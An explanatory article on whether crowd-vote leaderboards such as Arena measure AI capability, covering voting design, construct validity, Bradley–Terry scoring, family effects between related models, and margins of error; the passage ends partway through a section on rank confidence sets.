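# Can crowd preference leaderboards measure gains in AI model capability?

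## What crowd preference leaderboards do, and what a capability gain would be

A crowd preference leaderboard ranks AI models by votes from the public. Visitors ask whatever they like, two unnamed models reply, and each visitor's choice counts as a win for one model and a loss for the other. A statistical model turns the wins and losses into a score for each AI model, which sets its place in a public table. Most other tests of AI models use an answer key instead. A program marks each answer right or wrong, and the score is the share of right ones. The best-known crowd leaderboard is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is widely cited by AI developers. Whether a new model at the top means that AI can do more than it could before depends on what the votes measure.

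### One battle

Arena calls each comparison a battle. The visitor writes the prompt, which might be "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mont Blanc?" In *Chatbot Arena*, the site's founding paper, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they preset no prompts because they wanted a wide range of real requests.

The site then draws two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". Visitors can't choose the models. Suppose A correctly answers "about 85 °C" in one line, while B writes four paragraphs on air pressure, with a bold heading and a bulleted list, and gives the figure as 80 °C. The visitor can vote at once or send a follow-up message, which the same two models answer. The 243,000 or so conversations that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns, so at least two in three must have ended after the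 first pair of answers.

The visitor ends the battle by voting. Two of the buttons name a winner, a third declares a tie, and the last, labelled "both are bad", rejects both answers. A vote for A or B is a decisive vote, since it names a winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models the visitor's decision with three quantities: *q*_A and *q*_B, the quality of each answer as the visitor perceives it, and *r*, the lowest quality the visitor will accept. If neither *q* reaches *r*, the visitor presses "both are bad". Otherwise the answer with the higher *q* wins. The vote depends on perceived quality, and nothing in the procedure compares either answer with the truth.

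The voting buttons call for two kinds of judgment. Picking A or B only requires comparing two answers on the screen, while "both are bad" requires visitors to judge the answers against a standard of their own. About a fifth of all votes went to "both are bad" in May 2023 and again in August 2024. Chiang and colleagues built the site around comparison because they thought a large crowd of strangers was unlikely to apply the same marking scheme.

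The site reveals the two models' names after the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the official rankings. Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them, but those votes don't count. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mention a model or its maker, because a visitor could identify a model before voting by asking who built it.

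The public sees each model's rank, which in its basic form is one plus the number of models with a higher score. On 22 November 2026, the Arena (2026) text leaderboard listed 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, and StableLM Tuned Alpha 7B, a small model from 2023, ranked last.

### Where the arenas came from

Arena grew out of a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, a research collective that had also built the early open chatbot Vicuna, ran it at first. The earliest votes date from April 2023, and LMSYS announced the project publicly on 3 May in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes. The project moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024, and LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented the move as a graduation.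 It became a company in spring 2025 and dropped the "LM" from its name in January 2026. The company now sells evaluations to some of the developers whose models it ranks.

In June 2026, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the site had collected more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, and had over 10 million visitors a month. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because the site also offers a plain chat mode with no voting. The text leaderboard uses only some of these votes, since Arena also ranks models that make images and video, search the web or write web pages.

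Other organisations have copied the design. The French government runs Compar:IA, which opened in October 2024 under the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses about 137,000 decisive French-language votes from it. The procedure closely resembles Arena's, but visitors may pick the pair of models themselves, which matters when comparing the two leaderboards. Such battles produced 19% of those decisive votes. Compar:IA describes its ranking as a measure of preference and does not claim that it measures accuracy or technical capability.

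Under the instructions in TTS Arena's *Voting*, visitors listen to two synthetic voices reading the same line and choose the one that sounds more human. The crowd is hard to fault as a judge here because the question is how the voices sound to people, whereas the boiling point of water on Mont Blanc does not depend on what visitors think.

### Preference, capability and validity

Here, preference means a person's choice between two answers, and capability means how well a model does tasks whose results can be checked, regardless of how it presents the answer. This definition of capability leaves out qualities that people reasonably want from a chatbot, such as tact or a pleasant style, and it is not a mistake for a leaderboard to reward them. But capability is what most people have in mind when they ask whether AI is advancing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*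 (2026) argues, for example, that policymakers care little about a model's result on one mathematical test but a lot about whether it can do mathematics, since that decides whether it can be trusted to file taxes or price insurance.

Preference and capability should be related, because better answers please people. Visitors write their own prompts, so they usually know what they want, and they can check some answers directly, for example by pasting a formula into a spreadsheet to see whether it works. Crowd voting also avoids two weaknesses of tests with an answer key. Chiang and colleagues point out that the questions of a fixed test can leak into models' training data, and that for many complex tasks nobody can write an answer key. They also found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, but that comparison dates from early 2024, and the strongest models' mistakes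 have probably become harder for visitors to spot since then.

In the Mont Blanc example, the visitor asked because they did not know the answer. They vote for B because its reply is longer, tidier and apparently more thorough. The vote accurately records their preference, but it wrongly suggests that B is the more capable model.

Two things have gone wrong there. The first is that people reward presentation. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that answers with more bold text win more often, even after allowing for which model wrote them. They are rightly cautious about interpreting this, because presentation and substance tend to go together. A longer answer, for example, may be a more complete one.

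Voters also often cannot check whether an answer is true. Arena conceded this in July 2026, when it added an optional ranking that mixes votes with a measure of factual accuracy. Its researchers took a sample of battles, broke the answers into individual claims and had AI search agents estimate how likely each claim was to be true. By their estimates, answers in the text battles contained five such claims on average, and about 87% of claims were true. A typical pair of answers therefore contains around ten checkable claims, of which one or two are false, and a voter would have to look them up to know which. Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the preference score and the factual score, and called the two "largely orthogonal". This does not show that preference and capability are unrelated, because factual accuracy in this sense is only part of capability. A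 model that declines to say anything informative makes no false claims, but few people would call it capable.

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with attributes such as anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly, only how people behave on tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the word "construct" for an attribute that researchers postulate and assume a test to reflect, and they asked what would justify reading a test score as a measure of it. In their example, scores on some test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating, but not to show that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Further results make anxiety the better explanation. X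 also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is (0.45) and with how far a painful electric shock impairs a person's thinking (0.55). It barely correlates with social class or career aims, whereas a measure of ambition presumably would.

Validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the property that people use it to measure. For Arena that property is capability, and the rival explanation to rule out is presentation. Cronbach and Meehl caution that when two tests of the same construct disagree, we cannot tell from the disagreement alone which test is at fault, or whether the construct itself was unclear. So if Arena and a mathematics exam rank two models differently, the exam is not automatically right.

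Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, thought this approach relied too heavily on correlations. On their account, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, and researchers should study the process that connects the two. On Arena, that process runs through a person reading two answers. A correlation between capability and votes is not enough to meet the causal condition. A rich developer might train a more capable model and also put more work into its manner, and then capability and votes would rise together even if voters responded only to the manner.

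More votes do not solve these problems. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI testing, separates validity from reliability, which is how consistently a measurement gives the same result. Nine million votes can make a score very reliable, but if visitors cannot tell 85 °C from 80 °C, another nine million will reproduce the same error with greater precision.

### Three claims that a rank can support

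When model A stands above model B in the table, people draw on the fact to support claims of quite different strength:

1. Voters prefer A's answers to B's.
2. A is more capable than B.
3. A is more capable because more computation went into it.

Each claim drawn from a rank needs more evidence than the one before it, and the sections below cover the claims in this order.

A claim that people prefer one model to another needs enough sincere votes to rule out luck. Even then, it applies only to the people who visit Arena and the things they ask there. The visitors were volunteers, and 77% of the conversations that Chiang and colleagues had gathered by early 2024 were in English.

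To infer capability from preference, one has to rule out other explanations, including presentation, unchecked errors, and developers' own choices. Arena lets companies test many unreleased versions of a model under codenames before choosing one to release, and the version voters like best may not be the most capable.

The claim about computation is the one that matters for forecasting AI progress. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Researchers usually compare it in factors of ten, and they use "scaling" to mean gains that come from using more of it. Post-training is a further round of tuning after the main training run that shapes how the model answers, such as how long its replies are or when it refuses a request. A variant is a version of a model with different tuning or settings but the same underlying training run. Ideally, researchers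 would credit a gain to computation by comparing two models that differ only in training compute. Developers rarely release such a pair, since a new model usually has new data and new post-training as well as more training compute.

Variants of a single model, by contrast, are easy to find. On the November 2026 table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 appeared twice, with 1,503 points at the "High" setting, which gives it more room to reason before it answers, and 1,496 points without it. Some of that seven-point difference may be chance, and none of it can come from training compute. Gemini 4 Carbon in first place led Gemini 4 Argon in second by the same margin, so a gap of that size can appear without any difference in training compute.

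## How votes become scores

Each battle produces one vote, and a leaderboard has to turn these votes into a score for each AI model. The method for doing this is almost a century old. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to place things like handwriting samples and children's drawings on a scale of excellence, which nobody could measure directly. He started from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone shown the same two handwriting samples on several occasions will sometimes reverse their choice.

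On his account, a sample has no fixed quality in the judge's eyes. Its perceived quality varies from one judgment to the next around a typical value. When a judge compares two samples, the one with the higher perceived quality at that moment wins, so a single choice reveals only the sign of the difference. Many choices reveal more. If two samples have the same typical value, each should win half the time, and the further apart the typical values are, the more lopsided the record becomes. Thurstone's law turns the record into a distance:

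S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the typical values. The number x is read off a bell curve using the share of judgments that sample 1 wins. It is 0 for a 50% share, 0.25 for 60% and 1.28 for 90%. The σs measure how much each sample's perceived quality fluctuates, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgment. For example, a judge in a generous mood may overrate both samples, which makes r positive.

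This equation can't be solved if every pair has its own r, because each new pair adds an unknown as well as an observation. Thurstone therefore offered a series of simplifications. The simplest assumes that all samples fluctuate equally and that r is zero, so the distance depends only on x. He knew that this could mislead. His companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives an example with three specimens, in which B fluctuates 1.5 times as much as A, and C 1.5 times as much as B. People prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, yet the gap in typical quality between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B.

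### From win rates to points

Arena uses a close relative of Thurstone's simplest case, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. (The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had described the same idea in 1929, for ranking chess players.) The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single score and replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve, which has almost the same shape and is easier to work with. If AI models A and B have scores a and b, then in Arena's units

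P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

The formula uses only the gap between the scores. Each 400-point increase in the gap multiplies the higher-scoring model's odds of winning by ten. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that Arena multiplies the raw scores by 400 and adds 1,000 to put them in the same range as chess ratings, and calls the change "purely cosmetic".

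| Gap in points | Odds that the higher model wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

The scores make differences in win rate look larger than they are. Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 corresponds to a 51.0% win rate. Even a model 100 points ahead of another loses more than a third of their battles.

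Arena finds the scores by maximum likelihood. For any set of scores, the formula gives a probability to every vote in the record, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole record. A computer searches for the scores that make this product as large as possible. With only two models and a record of 60 wins to 40, the best gap is 70 points, which predicts a 60% win rate. With hundreds of models, no set of scores will match every pair's record exactly. In the basic version, the best-fitting scores still make each model's predicted number of wins, summed over all its battles, equal the number it actually won.

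Arena departs from the basic version by weighting votes, because the site favours pairs whose result is most uncertain. Chiang and colleagues divided each vote's weight by the probability that the site would pick that pair, which yields the scores that evenly chosen pairs would have produced. Arena has since published its current code as the package Arena-Rank, which includes a reweighting step for models with few battles. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company also releases a fraction of its votes so that outsiders can audit the rankings.

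### Why Arena gave up chess ratings

When Arena launched, it used the Elo system. Elo uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model, but updates ratings after each game. The winner takes K × (1 − p) points from the loser, where p is the winner's probability of winning, calculated from the ratings before the game, and K is a constant that someone has to choose. A more surprising win therefore moves more points.

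But the order of the games affects the result. Suppose two models start at 1,000 points, K is 32, and each wins one game against the other. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. A is now the favourite, so losing the second game lowers its score by about 17.5 points, to 998.5. If A loses first and then wins, it finishes on 1,001.5 with the same record.

Elo gives recent games more weight, which is reasonable for chess players because their strength changes, but a fixed version of an AI model does not improve or decline. Arena noticed early on that its Elo ratings were unstable, so it shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and combined the results. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) found that Elo scores for language models stabilize only with 100 or more reorderings. In December 2023, Arena switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order.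 Angelopoulos et al. explain that a score updated after each vote can follow a changing population but never converges, while a score fitted to all the votes converges if the underlying value is fixed.

That condition forced Arena to separate two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March and June 2023, whose votes it had been pooling as if they were one model. Once separated, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, so the March version would be expected to win 57% of battles between them. Arena was unsure whether visitors really preferred the March version or whether the visitors had changed, so it put that version back online to collect new votes.

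### The zero point and the absolute level

If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gaps between models would stay the same, and so would the predicted win rates. The votes therefore can't determine where zero is, so Arena has to choose a reference point. For its charts of scores over time, it fixes Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points whenever it recalculates the scores (Arena, 2025). The other scores are set relative to Mixtral's, so a score of 1,500 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other models' scores.

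The votes also cannot establish an absolute level of quality. If every AI model's answers became worse by the same perceived amount, visitors would split their votes as before and the scores would not change. The "both are bad" button could help, but the older Arena code (Hugging Face hosts a copy) treats it as a tie. A vote that two answers are both terrible therefore affects the scores the same way as a vote that two excellent answers are tied.

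The mean score of the five leading text models on Arena has risen since May 2023, when the leaderboard's published history begins. The rise shows that visitors prefer the newer leaders to the older ones by a growing margin, but not whether the newer leaders are good enough for any particular purpose.

### Linking models from different years

A model from 2024 and a model from 2026 can have scores on the same scale even if no visitor has compared them. In Arena's tables, for example, a tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, has 1,280 points. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B has 1,382, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 1,506.

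The 102-point gap between Gemma and Qwen corresponds to odds of 1.80 to 1 in Qwen's favour, and the 124-point gap between Qwen and Fable to odds of 2.04 to 1 in Fable's favour. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds along this chain, so Fable should beat Gemma 1.80 × 2.04 = 3.67 times for every loss, a win rate of 79%. The 226-point gap between Fable and Gemma corresponds to the same odds. In practice, hundreds of models form thousands of such chains, and the fit averages over them.

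A strong new model makes the older models lose more often, but it doesn't lower their scores as long as its results are consistent with the existing gaps between them. Suppose A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, and a new model C beats A 76% of the time and B 85% of the time. Those rates correspond to leads of 200 and 300 points, so C enters at 1,500 and the other two scores don't change. If A now plays half its battles against each opponent, its overall win rate drops from 64% to 44%, but its score stays at 1,300 because the 200-point gap between A and C already accounts for those losses.

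Adding a new model changes the older models' scores if its results don't fit them. Suppose A won 64% of its battles with B, which on their own put A 100 points ahead. A new model, C, then has as many battles with each of them as they had with each other, and beats both 76% of the time. C's results imply that A and B are equally strong. The maximum likelihood fit to all the battles puts A about 72 points ahead, which predicts that A beats B 60% of the time, below the 64% observed.

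This arithmetic assumes that the chain's links are comparable, and in particular that the visitors who compared Gemma with Qwen would judge much like those who compared Qwen with Fable. A later section discusses whether that is true.

### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties, which made up 31% of the 57,477 Arena battles that Xing (2026) analysed in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. When Arena switched to Bradley–Terry, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model.

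How a leaderboard counts ties affects the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose that in 100 battles A wins 45, B wins 25 and 30 are ties. If ties are left out, A wins 64% of the votes, which corresponds to a gap of 102 points. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, A wins 60% and the gap shrinks to 70 points. On a leaderboard that splits ties this way, the win rates in the table above include half of the ties, so the higher-rated model wins a larger share of the decisive votes than the table shows.

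### Is one score per model enough?

Thurstone later wrote, in *The Measurement of Value*, that the unit of his scale was "frankly subjective" but that the law still allowed checks of internal consistency. The Bradley–Terry model allows a strict check. Odds multiply along a chain, so A's record against B and B's record against C determine what A's record against C should be. *Elo Uncovered* reported in 2023 that language models sometimes fail to form a consistent order, with A beating B and B beating C but A not beating C, especially when the models perform similarly.

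The multiplication relies on Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist Duncan Luce set out in a 1959 book. The axiom holds that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If that is true, one number per option is enough to predict the odds of every choice.

The economist Gérard Debreu published a counterexample a year later, using two recordings of the same symphony and one of a string quartet. The choice between a symphony and a quartet is mostly a matter of taste. If listeners choose the first symphony recording over the quartet 50% of the time, and the second over the quartet 48% of the time, multiplying the odds implies that the first should beat the second only 52% of the time. But taste in genres no longer matters when a listener compares two recordings of the same symphony. If the first has the better orchestra, it might win 80% of the time.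 Giving each recording a single score cannot produce all three percentages.

Thurstone's equation shows why. The perceived qualities of the two recordings rise and fall together, because a listener in the mood for a symphony likes both more. Their correlation, r, is therefore high, which shrinks the square root in the equation, so a small gap in typical quality produces a lopsided win-loss record.

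### Votes between near-copies

AI models come in families, as the recordings do. Developers release dated versions of one model, several sizes of one generation, and successive generations that share data and training methods. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested whether Debreu's problem arises among such models, using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024.

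Before looking at the votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes of one generation, two other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then refitted the Bradley–Terry model with an extra multiplier on the score gap for each kind of related pair. A multiplier above 1 means that votes between related models are more lopsided than their scores imply. The estimates, with 95% intervals in parentheses, were 1.37 for versions of one model (1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for sizes of one generation (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19). A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and a predicted 70% to 76%.

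Meta's Llama 3 is an example of this effect. The 70-billion-parameter version beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles, but their results against the same other models imply a win rate of only 60.3%. These rates correspond to gaps of about 105 and 73 points. With this many votes, chance would typically shift the direct figure by around half a percentage point, so it does not explain a difference of 4.4 percentage points.

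The same comparison works without a fitted multiplier. For each pair of models, Bakshi and colleagues compared the direct record with the one implied by shared opponents, which uses entirely separate votes. The two records agreed almost perfectly for unrelated models, with a slope of 0.99. The slope was 1.28 for different versions, 1.23 for different sizes and 1.10 for models from one lab.

Arena did not run this as an experiment, so other things might distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones. The most worrying is timing. Arena shows new models often just after launch, frequently against their predecessors, at a moment when the mix of visitors may be unusual. The multipliers survived separate scores for each week, however, and the one for versions grew when the researchers left out each model's first four weeks. Unrelated models that launched within a fortnight of each other showed no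 effect, with a multiplier of 0.99. Their other checks changed the size of the effect more than its direction:

| Analysis of the 2023–24 votes | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, decisive votes only | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as half a win each, Arena's rule | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Ties as a third possible outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| English prompts only | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
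| Coding prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Separate scores for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Without each model's first four weeks | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

The treatment of ties matters most. Visitors call a tie in 44% of battles between versions of the same model, compared with 35% between unrelated models, so battles between near-copies tend to end in either a tie or a clear verdict. Under Arena's own rule for ties, the extra ties offset part of the extra decisiveness, and roughly half of the excess disappears.

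A newer set of 135,634 votes on 53 models, from April to July 2025, gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together, they differ from 1 by more than chance would explain (p = 0.004), but the separate estimates are imprecise. With a stricter minimum number of votes per pair, the interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37. I consider this weak support, because it points the same way as the larger study but doesn't settle how big the effect is for recent models.

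The cause of the family effect is less certain. Pairs whose answers use similar words and formatting get more decisive votes, and similarity of wording accounted for nearly all of the family effect in the 2025 data, though not in the 2024 data. This fits Debreu's account. If two versions of one model both answer the Mont Blanc question in four paragraphs with a bold heading, the layout can't decide the vote, so other differences must. There is also some direct evidence that perceived qualities are correlated, as Thurstone's r requires. In the earlier PRISM study, 1,396 people rated up to four answers on one screen. Using its data, Bakshi and colleagues found that, after allowing for each model's usual rating, the correlation between ratings was 0.50 for two versions of a model and 0.14 for unrelated models.

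Arena's votes can't fully test Luce's axiom, because a visitor never sees more than two answers. Bakshi and colleagues therefore had four language models, acting as judges, choose among two or three answers. If Debreu is right, adding a near-copy of one answer should take votes mainly from that answer and so improve the other answer's odds against it. When they pooled choices over all prompts, those odds rose by about 10%. Within individual prompts the shift was smaller, and its interval included zero. Part of the pooled effect may reflect that related models do well and badly on the same prompts.

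### Limited attention

Xing gives another reason why one score per model might fail. Reading two long answers takes effort, so visitors will miss differences that are hard to find. A vote share near 50% can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way few people notice. In Xing's model, the log-odds are the true difference in quality multiplied by the attention the comparison receives, plus any bias toward one side. If attention were the same for all pairs, the fitted scores would only be compressed. If it varies from pair to pair, the scores can come out in the wrong order.

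Xing gives an example, shown here with illustrative point values. Model A is better than B, and B is better than C. A's advantages are subtle, so it beats each of the others by only 20 points, or 53% of votes. C's faults are obvious beside B, so B beats C by 100 points, or 64% of votes. The best-fitting scores then put B about a dozen points above A, even though A beats both. The order also depends on how often the site shows each pair, since the fit is a compromise among the pairs that visitors saw.

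To look for such inconsistencies in real votes, Xing took 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models and found that 4.2% of the voting pattern could not be reproduced by giving each model a single score. Simulated votes that obeyed the Bradley–Terry model gave 2.5% on average and exceeded 4.2% less than one time in a hundred. So the violation is real but small, and it was largest for coding prompts, where checking an answer takes the most work. Xing notes that the result does not establish limited attention as the cause, because pooling different prompts and voters can produce the same pattern.

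Bakshi and colleagues point out that limited attention predicts weak, noisy votes between models that are hard to tell apart, whereas votes between near-copies are unusually decisive. This doesn't strictly contradict the limited-attention account, since Xing's attention term can take any value for any pair, and perhaps visitors find a difference more easily when the two answers are otherwise alike. But because the term can take any value, the account doesn't predict the family pattern, whereas Debreu's example does.

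### What this does to the leaderboard

Correcting the scores for relationships between models hardly changes the models' order. About 89% of Arena's votes are between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues applied the correction to the 2023–24 scores, the average model moved by 2.2 points and the largest move was 8. No two versions or sizes of the same model swapped places.

The score gap between a model and its successor mostly reflects how each version did against other companies' models, and it understates how often visitors would choose the new version over the old one. The size of the understatement depends on the test. On votes held back from the fit, Bakshi and colleagues found that the predicted log-odds between models in the same family were about 9% too small. When they applied the full multipliers to later releases, the correction was too large, and a multiplier of about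 1.1 worked best. For new models, increasing the gap by 10% is therefore a better guess than the 37% from the main analysis. A published gap of 50 points would become 55, and the new version's predicted win rate over the old one would rise from 57.1% to 57.9%.

The correction makes no practical difference for small gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 scored seven points higher with its "High" setting than without it, and even the 1.37 multiplier would raise that gap to fewer than ten points, or a 51.4% win rate. A more lopsided vote between versions also does not imply a larger difference in capability.

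A lab that wants to know whether visitors prefer its new version to the old one would get a more accurate answer from direct battles between the two. Bakshi and colleagues used their fitted model to simulate this approach and an indirect one, in which the new version faces unrelated opponents. With 1,000 decisive votes, the typical error in the estimated win rate was 1.5 percentage points for the direct approach and 3.0 for the indirect one. Tripling the votes cut the direct error to 0.9 but the indirect error only to 2.7, since most of the indirect error came from assuming that each model has a single score.

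## How precise the scores and ranks are

Arena prints a margin beside every score. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points with a margin of "±10", which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1,517 to 1,537. If Arena repeatedly collected the same number of votes and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes would produce. The margin covers only chance variation in who voted and what they voted on. It doesn't account for whether one score per model is enough or whether voters reward the right things.

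### Where the margin comes from

The margin depends mainly on the number of votes. If a model has *n* decisive votes against equally strong opponents, its expected win rate is 50%, and its observed win rate will typically differ from that by 50/√n percentage points. This typical difference, the standard error, is half a percentage point with 10,000 votes.

To turn this into points, use the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. Near 50%, each extra point of score adds 0.144 percentage points to the win rate, so one percentage point is worth 6.95 points of score. The standard error of the score is therefore 347/√n points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives

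margin = 1.96 × 347/√n ≈ 681/√n points

Because of the square root, a model needs four times as many votes to halve its margin.

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's tables from a Chinese technology news site, lists the votes behind the leading scores. The formula reproduces the margins on the text leaderboard of 23 November 2026 quite well:

| Model | Score | Votes | 681/√n | Published margin |
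|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 4,262 | ±10.4 | ±10 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,513 | 5,555 | ±9.1 | ±9 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,511 | 16,158 | ±5.4 | ±6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 27,193 | ±4.1 | ±5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 | 45,315 | ±3.2 | ±4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | 84,188 | ±2.3 | ±3 |

The formula fits partly by luck, because it leaves out factors that have opposite effects on the error. Ties shrink the error, because half a win is the expected result between two equal models and adds no scatter. Uneven matchups increase it, because their results are easier to predict, and a battle between models 200 points apart yields about 27% less information than one between equals. Uncertainty in the opponents' scores and Arena's reweighting of votes also add some error. These last two effects probably explain why the published margins of the most heavily voted models are slightly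 wider than the formula predicts.

Arena also publishes what appears to be the same table without ties. In the mid-November version, Gemini 4 Carbon keeps 3,309 of its 4,273 votes. Its lead over the eighth-placed model grows by about a quarter, from 25 points to 31, but its margin grows by nearly a third, from ±10 to ±13. Leaving out ties therefore makes the gaps look bigger without making the models any easier to tell apart.

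### The margin on a gap

Most readers care less about one score than about the gap between two. If the errors in two scores are independent, their margins combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

margin of the gap = √(margin A² + margin B²)

The margin of error for the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points. Carbon led by 7 points, so the interval runs from a 4-point lead for Argon to an 18-point lead for Carbon.

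Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a common but overly strict test of whether their scores differ. Argon's interval ran from 1,515 to 1,525 and Muse Wonder's from 1,505 to 1,517. These overlap, but the gap between the scores was 9 points with a margin of 7.8, so the interval for the gap excludes zero. When two models have equal margins, their intervals stop overlapping only once the gap exceeds two margins, but a gap of more than 1.41 margins is enough to show a difference.

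The triangle rule is an approximation because two models on a leaderboard share opponents and may have battled each other, which links the errors in their scores. Direct battles are especially useful for measuring the gap between two models. If A and B each collect *n* votes against other models whose scores are well known, the standard error of their gap is 491/√n points. If they collect *n* votes against each other, it is 347/√n, and this takes only *n* votes in total instead of 2*n* because each vote counts for both models.

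### How many votes a gap needs

An interval can miss a real gap. If the true gap happens to equal its margin, chance will push the observed gap below the margin half the time, and the interval will then include zero. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the stated size. For that, the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors wide. That is 1.96 for the interval plus 0.84 as a buffer against bad luck. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 × 491/√n and solving for *n* gives

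votes for each model ≈ 1,890,000 / gap²

| True gap | Win rate | Votes each, against other models | Battles, if they only meet each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | 75,800 | 37,900 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 18,900 | 9,500 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 4,700 | 2,400 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 760 | 380 |

Arena can therefore detect a 50-point gap with a few hundred votes, but a 10-point gap takes 18,900. Five of the top ten models on 23 November had that many votes, and only Claude Opus 4.6 had enough to detect a 5-point gap. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,262 votes, so its true lead over Argon would have had to be about 16 points for Arena to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

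### From points to places

On the same table, the tenth model had 1,501 points and the thirtieth had 1,482, a gap of 19 points over twenty places, or about one point per place. A one-point lead corresponds to between one and two extra wins in a thousand battles. The tenth model would be expected to beat the thirtieth only 52.7% of the time. In this part of the table, a margin of ±5 points covers about ten places.

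Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro moved several places within two weeks while its score barely changed. On 16 November, IT之家 listed it 24th with 1,485 points, ±10, on 3,995 votes. A week later it was 29th with 1,482 points, and the drop in score was less than a third of its margin. Three new models had also entered above it, which would have moved it to 27th even if its score had not changed. By the 30 November edition it had gained one point and risen to 27th.

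That edition shows the same top-ten scores as Arena's own page dated 22 November. The tenth model still had 1,501 points and the thirtieth 1,482. Claude Opus 4.8 had fallen from 27th on 16 November to 30th, with the same 1,482 points. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, still had a margin of ±10 because it wasn't gaining votes. Its count had fallen from 4,273 to 4,255 in two weeks, presumably because Arena removes some votes later.

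Arena publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank to show how uncertain the rank is. It defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst possible rank as one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. On Arena's mid-November table, ninth-placed Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62,675 votes and a margin of ±4, but its rank spread ran from 4th to 20th. The spread is wider than the model's own margin suggests because the scores of nearby models are uncertain too.

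### Rank confidence sets

The rank spread comes from the interval around each score. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) object to this method in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*. They point out that a model's rank depends only on the gaps between its score and the other models' scores, so a valid method has to start from the uncertainty in those gaps. Using a separate interval for each score can give a range of ranks that is too wide or that misses the true rank too often.

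A rank confidence set is the range of ranks that the votes can't rule out for a model. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, construct one in three steps:

1. Compare the model with every other model on the table, and ask two questions of each: is the other model better, and is it worse? Each question gets a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large in that direction if the two models were really equal.
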